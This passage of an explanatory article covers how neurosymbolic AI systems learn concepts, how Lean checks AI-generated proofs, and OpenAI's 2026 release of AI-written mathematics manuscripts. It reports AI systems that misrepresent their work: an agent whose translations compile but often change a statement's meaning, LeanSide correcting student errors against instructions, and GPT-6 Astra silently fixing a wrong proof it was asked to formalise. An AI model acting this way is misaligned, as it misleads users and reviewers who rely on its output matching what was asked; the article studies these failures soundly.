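The first, reconstruction, requires the system to redraw the input from its concepts. This discourages a network from merging two concepts, because merging loses information needed to redraw the input. It doesn't discourage swapping them, because a second network can learn to draw a pedestrian whenever the first outputs "red light".

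The second remedy is to label some of the concepts directly. In the digit example, a few labelled pictures of 2s would be enough to expose the shifted reading, because it is the only alternative that preserves all the sums. But a driving system may have dozens of concepts, and people have to label examples of each one that the rules leave ambiguous. This loses part of the benefit of learning from final answers alone.

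*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) aims to use very few labels. Its method compares each new input with a handful of labelled examples and uses the similarity while learning to satisfy the rules. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that it learns significantly better concepts on two artificial tasks and on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes. The approach is promising, but it depends on whether inputs that the network treats as similar show the same concept. Marconato and colleagues had earlier found reasoning shortcuts hard to remove and doubted that existing hybrids were as trustworthy as people assumed.

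Whichever remedy developers use, they should measure the accuracy of each concept on labelled examples as well as that of the final answer. The confused car would score 100% on stopping, but it would fail a test on pictures with only a pedestrian or only a red light.

### A network that proposes proofs

In another kind of hybrid, the network generates a solution and a symbolic program checks it. Google DeepMind (2024) built AlphaProof this way. The system combines a language model with AlphaZero, a method that learns by trial and reward, and writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, gives the details.

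*A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (Nature Asia, 2025) explains that the reasoning of ordinary language models is hard to verify because they write it in everyday language. It reports that AlphaProof's developers automatically translated 80 million mathematical statements into Lean, and that the system learned by trying to prove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

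A mistake by the digit reader carries through the logic program into the answer, whereas Lean rejects any bad step that AlphaProof's network proposes, so only time is lost. A network that is usually wrong can therefore still be part of a reliable system. In *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search*, for example, the best agent settled only 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, but that low success rate is no reason to doubt the nine proofs that Lean accepted.

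This design works only for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Theorem proving is one such task, but no program can check whether a photograph contains a pedestrian without solving the original recognition problem again.

The user of a checked proof has to trust Lean and make sure that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or use the keyword "sorry", which lets an author skip a step. Checking that the statement in Lean matches what the mathematician meant is harder.

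### When the checked statement is the wrong one

Small details can change the meaning of a formal statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, lists common mistakes, including missing brackets, omitted conditions and misunderstandings of how Lean treats numbers. In Lean, subtracting one natural number from another never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The rule that (*a* − *b*) + *b* equals *a* therefore fails when *b* is larger than *a*, and (3 − 5) + 5 gives 5 instead of 3.

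A mistake in formalizing a statement will probably attract attention if it makes the statement impossible to prove, but may go unnoticed if it makes the statement easier to prove. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that there is one point where the function is at least as high as at every other point. Swapping the order of "there is" and "for every" gives "for every point, there is a point where the function is at least as high", which is trivially true because the two points can be the same. Lean will accept a proof of either version. In the paper's pilot study, 19% of automatic translations of graduate-level statements changed the meaning.

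Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the problem on 227 university-level statements. The strongest contrast came from an AI agent with access to tools. Lean accepted 87.2% of its translations as well formed, but only 57.7% were also judged faithful in meaning by two language models. These judges sometimes reject faithful translations, so the true gap may be smaller than 29.5 points. The agent received feedback on whether its code compiled, but not on whether the code preserved the statement's meaning. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in well-formed statements, but nearly half of that gain failed the test of meaning.

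Translation into a formal language is more likely to change a faulty argument than a sound one. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proofs into Lean, and experts found that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean wouldn't accept the step as written, so the system corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning. A teacher who relied on the Lean version would have missed the error.

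### OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

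Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to the repository, about 42% of the release's main results have a Lean formalisation. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the release to be correct or repairable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority that Lean hasn't checked. Another mathematician, Alex Townsend, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). For an earlier and much smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had formalised all ten results.

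The release therefore mixes two levels of evidence. The model's error rate matters only for results without a faithful Lean statement, and outsiders can't calculate it. OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, but Sutherland notes that it hasn't published the ones the model failed to solve. The withdrawals also show how one error can spread through results that build on each other, as a false parent fact does in a family tree.

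Even when a result has been formalised, the proof in the accompanying paper may remain unchecked. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they don't match. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker.

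They show how this can happen with a much simpler theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" based on the factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which are wrong because their product at *x* = 0 is −1 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted this proof even though the original argument was wrong.

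Bastounis and colleagues don't claim OpenAI's written proof contains an error. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians who only need to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the Lean version, provided it states the theorem correctly. Anyone who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in their own work still has to check the written argument by hand.
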